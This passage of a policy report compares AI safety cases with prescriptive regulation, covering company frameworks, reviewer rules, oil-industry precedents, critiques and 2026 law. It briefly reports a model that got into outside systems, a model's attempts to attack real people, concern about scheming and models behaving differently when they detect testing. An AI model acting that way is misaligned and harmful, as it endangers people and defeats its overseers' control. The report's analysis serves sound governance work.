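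Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when the trust requests one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Its strict rules for choosing reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. But reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

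Companies depart most sharply from the authors' advice on what to do when a safety argument fails. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now, if it lacks a strong safety argument for a model that can automate AI research, it commits to delaying the model only if it has a clear lead. If its competitors have all made strong arguments for such models, it promises to match their precautions. It reasons that a developer that stops alone may leave the field to those with the weakest protections. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. The concern about rivals is serious, but a safety case that a company may set aside because of its competitors no longer works as a "go/no go" test.

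### A published report compared with a safety case

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, whose argument about misalignment is described above, has most of what a safety case needs. Its scope is in one way wider than a safety case's, because it covers a group of models and their use both inside and outside the company. Anthropic had not released one of these models, Model 2, but its staff already used it heavily.

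The argument is the strongest part. Anthropic numbers its claims and makes separate ones about reversible and irreversible harm. Another separate claim is that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which is where a reviewer looking for an omission would start. The evidence includes evaluations of the systems that monitor how staff use the models, and the company lists its main limitations.

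The objective is much vaguer. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that their systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely, but a reviewer cannot tell how large an increase counts as substantial. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A safety case has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A Risk Report could in principle conclude that the risk is high and that the company should go ahead anyway, though readers would at least learn whether the company believes the risk is acceptable or high.

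### Researchers' doubts

Some researchers prefer risk reports for this reason. An informal email survey of people who work on safety cases drew only a handful of answers, which the surveyor supplemented with published views, so it doesn't represent the whole field, but it shows some of the disagreements. Joshua Clymer, first author of the 2024 paper that set out the four families of argument, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fears the opposite, because people whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't.

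They also differ on feasibility. Clymer thinks companies can already write good safety cases for some risks, such as help with biological weapons, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. Clymer expects high assurance against extinction-level threats from AI far beyond human ability to be at least five years away. Greenblatt doubts that companies could manage the necessary security, or protection against scheming, if such systems arrive within about four years.

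Greenblatt expects safety cases to have only small effects on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones, and thinks companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily if they cannot make a strong one. Events in 2026 count somewhat against this last prediction. Besides OpenAI's pause in training, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies stopped something valuable without a law forcing them to. But OpenAI did so after a model had already got into outside systems, whereas a safety case is supposed to give a company the reason to stop beforehand.

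## How regulators would use safety cases

A regulator could require safety cases only for information. Developers would have to submit one when they deployed a frontier model, but the regulator could not block the release or punish a weak argument. Buhl and colleagues saw this as an extension of American reporting requirements, which President Trump has since revoked. Officials would learn how leading companies handle risk, which could help them write rules for less advanced systems. They would also practice reviewing safety cases before their verdicts had consequences, and could seek enforcement powers later if the evidence of serious risk grew.

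A regulator could also use safety cases to judge compliance. The law would impose a general duty to manage risk, the developer would choose how to meet it, and the regulator would read the safety case to decide whether the developer had done enough. That decision could come before release, if developers need an approved safety case to get a licence, or after something has gone wrong, when the question is whether the developer was negligent. In a negligence inquiry, the safety case would be a dated record of what the developer knew and assumed. That could encourage honest work, but a company worried about liability might write down as little as possible.

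Offshore petroleum has a licensing system of this kind, which Andrew Hopkins describes from British and Australian practice in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). The operator identifies every major hazard on an installation and chooses controls. It must explain to the regulator how it found the hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it preferred one control to another. If the regulator accepts the argument, the operator gets its licence. Inspectors later visit to check that the controls named in the safety case work. Such an inspector would have had reason to check the biological-weapons classifiers that were off for 11 months at Anthropic.

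Most such systems also impose a general duty to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the leading legal interpretation, an operator must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator can therefore reject a poor method even when no specific rule forbids it.

### Safety cases compared with specific rules

The main alternative is specific rules, which prescribe particular tests or safeguards and leave the developer no choice of method. Buhl and her co-authors do not think either approach is better in the abstract.

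Safety cases are more flexible than rules that name specific safeguards, because a developer can change its methods without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rules. They also reward innovation, since a company that invents a better safeguard can make a stronger argument for safety, while it would gain nothing under a rule that names a different one. And they make the developer responsible for finding adequate precautions, and the developer usually has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

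This last advantage can look like a defect. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Safety cases are compatible with that demand if the government sets the objective, such as a risk threshold, and the company chooses only how to meet it. If the company also sets the objective, the campaigners' concern is reasonable.

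Rules are more transparent than safety cases. They are usually public, clear and fairly short, so outsiders can see whether the regulator enforces them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard to tell whether the regulator has been lenient. Sett and co-authors suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. Rules are also easier to enforce consistently, since less depends on an official's judgement. They are often cheaper for the developer, which knows in advance what will pass, although a badly written rule can force it to pay for useless precautions.

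Companies can game either system. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million over its Texas City refinery. BP disputed that its existing relief valves had to meet a standard that the industry's own association had published as a "recommended practice". It argued that a recommendation was not mandatory and that most American refineries did not comply with it. Hopkins argues that such technicalities would not help a company under a general duty to reduce risk. But a company under that duty can still write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe system and hope that the reviewer misses the flaw.

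Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, could also happen under either approach. Rulemaking and legislation are obvious targets for lobbyists. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Safety cases give lobbyists less text to influence, but officials could favour a company in any review. Officials who never have to work out good practice themselves may also come to depend on the companies to tell them what it is.

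Regulators need a lot of work to write rules and keep them up to date, but little to check whether developers follow them. Safety cases may take less work to set up, but each one needs its own expert review.

### Six conditions, then and now

"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" lists six conditions that favour safety cases over rules. Most are at least as true in late 2026 as in 2024.

Rules are hard to write when experts have little confidence about which precautions work. Sett and co-authors thought this likely for frontier AI, because the systems were new, general-purpose, fast-changing and poorly understood. Experts still lack that confidence on the largest questions, such as how to show that a model will behave the same way when it detects no sign of testing. But some useful rules now look easy to write, such as requiring a company to keep its classifiers switched on and check them every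 week, because they don't depend on a theory of alignment.

Rules also do more harm if governments are slow to change them, because they lock in outdated practices. The authors judged that a more flexible approach suited an industry moving this fast. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the core of a federal discussion draft became a bill in seven weeks but was still not law by December. Most measures in another proposal would not take effect until 18 months after passage. Inability arguments about cyberattacks, meanwhile, went out of date in about two years. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, also argues against "freezing" rules in place, but proposes a market of independent verifiers as the remedy.

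Sett and coauthors thought developers probably knew much more than regulators, even though several governments had set up AI safety institutes. The institutes have since become capable testers, as AISI's work on the Astra models shows. But companies now use powerful models internally before anyone outside sees them, so the gap has probably not closed. This gap is weaker support for safety cases than it looks, because although it makes sense for the better-informed developer to write the argument, the regulator is then badly placed to notice what the developer left out.

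The paper said only that high risk was "possible", citing disagreement among experts. The argument that the risk is high is stronger now, after OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating and Mythos 5's attempts to attack real people. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks for months. None of this amounts to a catastrophe, and experts still disagree about how likely one is.

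The authors also thought a requirement would probably cover few developers, though they were unsure this would last. The number is still small; the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. But there would be more safety cases than developers, because each model would need its own. Anthropic and OpenAI each released more than one frontier model in the second half of 2026, whereas an offshore platform may stand for decades.

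Finally, the authors thought the companies could afford safety cases, because frontier AI is so expensive to build that only rich companies do it. The federal draft of June 2026 applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax, and a firm of that size can pay people to write a safety case.

### Turning proven practices into rules

Buhl and colleagues want regulators to remain free to combine approaches and change them over time. Regulators could write rules for well-understood risks, or require particular safeguards, and use safety cases for the rest. As frontier AI advanced, they could identify the best practices in past safety cases and require them for later systems of similar capability.

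This fits the six conditions well. By the time many companies can build a system of a given capability, some of them will probably be smaller firms for which a safety case would be a heavy burden, and regulators will have some experience of what works. The danger is that regulators could require a practice because all the leading companies used it, even though nobody has shown that it made their systems safer.

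Older industries already combine safety cases with prescriptive rules. Hopkins calls it a misconception that safety cases mean abandoning such rules. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, recommended both, and Britain followed his advice.

### Leveson, the Nimrod and the evidence

Nancy Leveson set out the best-known objections to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and summarised them in a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main worry is confirmation bias: people trying to argue that a system is safe look for support and overlook evidence against them. Leveson thinks most published safety cases are wrong as a result. Reviewers have the same bias, so adding one does not necessarily fix the problem.

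Leveson also doubts that any regulator could employ experts in every kind of argument a company might make. The post describes a European regulator who accepted probabilistic safety arguments because the designs had become too complex for regulators to understand. Leveson asked how the regulator could then know the probabilities were even reasonable, and got no answer. The question is harder to answer for AI because developers do not fully understand their systems either.

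The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the military had developed a culture of "paper safety", with overlong documents, routine outsourcing, audits that looked only at process, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

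Defenders of safety cases draw a different lesson. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Hopkins points out that the Air Force approved the document internally and never showed it to an outside regulator. Both points are fair, and the second makes the Nimrod mainly a warning about self-regulation. But they don't fully answer the criticism, because a regulator needs a method that gives some protection even when people apply it carelessly.

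Peter Wilkinson (2014), who helped regulate the North Sea after Piper Alpha, reviewed Leveson's 2011 paper. Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases so hard. But Wilkinson finds no support for Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. Leveson also cited American nuclear submarines as having an excellent safety record without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that one navy runs a few similar designs, whereas offshore installations vary widely and belong to many companies. Frontier AI has few operators, like the submarines, but its designs change much faster.

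Neither side has much evidence. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little serious research on whether a safety case improves safety more than spending the same effort on something else. Published safety cases are scarce, companies cannot share their data, and researchers lack comparison groups. Reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. That is a real benefit, but it does not prove that there were fewer disasters. The benefit may also depend on engineers doing the thinking themselves, so a company might lose it by having an AI write its safety case.

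Leveson concedes that there are few objective studies, but notes that civil aviation uses prescriptive rules and has one of the best accident records. But aviation regulators developed those rules over decades of investigating crashes. AI regulators have no such history, and nobody wants to learn about catastrophic risks by investigating catastrophes.

### Who would review them

Sett and his co-authors accept much of this criticism. They say the core lesson from other industries is that safety cases need a capable review body, and that decision-makers should be wary of relying too heavily on them until one exists. The body would need expertise in frontier AI and risk assessment, powers to gather information, access to the models, and secure storage for commercial secrets. It might have to pay more than usual government salaries. They also suggest an appeals process or regular audits of the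 reviewers, and a provisional body that starts by giving advice and gains decision-making powers later.

This answers the complaint about expertise well but only partly addresses confirmation bias, since an expert can be as biased as anyone. A third party's "risk case" would do more to counter that bias.

Staffing may be less of an obstacle for AI than it was for oil. In 2014 Leveson reported that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, while the United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. There are about five frontier AI developers, so a government could assign a whole team to each. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. It also warns that a requirement to pass review before release would constrain developers only to the extent that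 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up.

For now, regulators should ask for safety cases but not rely on them. That is hard for a licensing authority, because it has to decide whether to grant a license. It is therefore more natural to start by requiring safety cases for information.

The authors recommend that governments:

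- encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, for instance through voluntary commitments and a secure way to submit them, and later offer feedback;
- help companies write them, by funding research, templates and case studies and eventually issuing guidance;
- support a network of outside auditors and evaluators, with funding or other financial incentives;
- consider using safety cases to assess compliance with safety requirements, taking account of the state of the industry, the methods and the regulator's capacity.

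### The law in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which correspond to the argument and scope of a safety case. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

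California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They do not have to argue that the model is safe enough, and no official reviews it before release. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, but a developer with a lenient framework can comply easily. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended, takes much the same approach and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing such frameworks.

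Congress has before it three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The paper does not describe any requirement for developers to argue that a model is safe.

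The proposals differ in who does the testing and in whether the developer or the government must act first. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but no developer could release an advanced model without approval. That requirement makes it the closest of the three to a safety-case licence. If the government had only the power to block a release, it would have to find a reason to do so.

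The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment. It would therefore cover internal use, which Buhl and colleagues largely left out. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court hearing such a claim might find a safety case useful even if the law did not require one.

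For now, the United States relies largely on promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the pact as self-regulatory. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If a company had written a safety case, its auditor could review it. Otherwise, the auditor may check only that the company's controls exist and that its staff follow them, much like the audits "of process only" that Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod crash.
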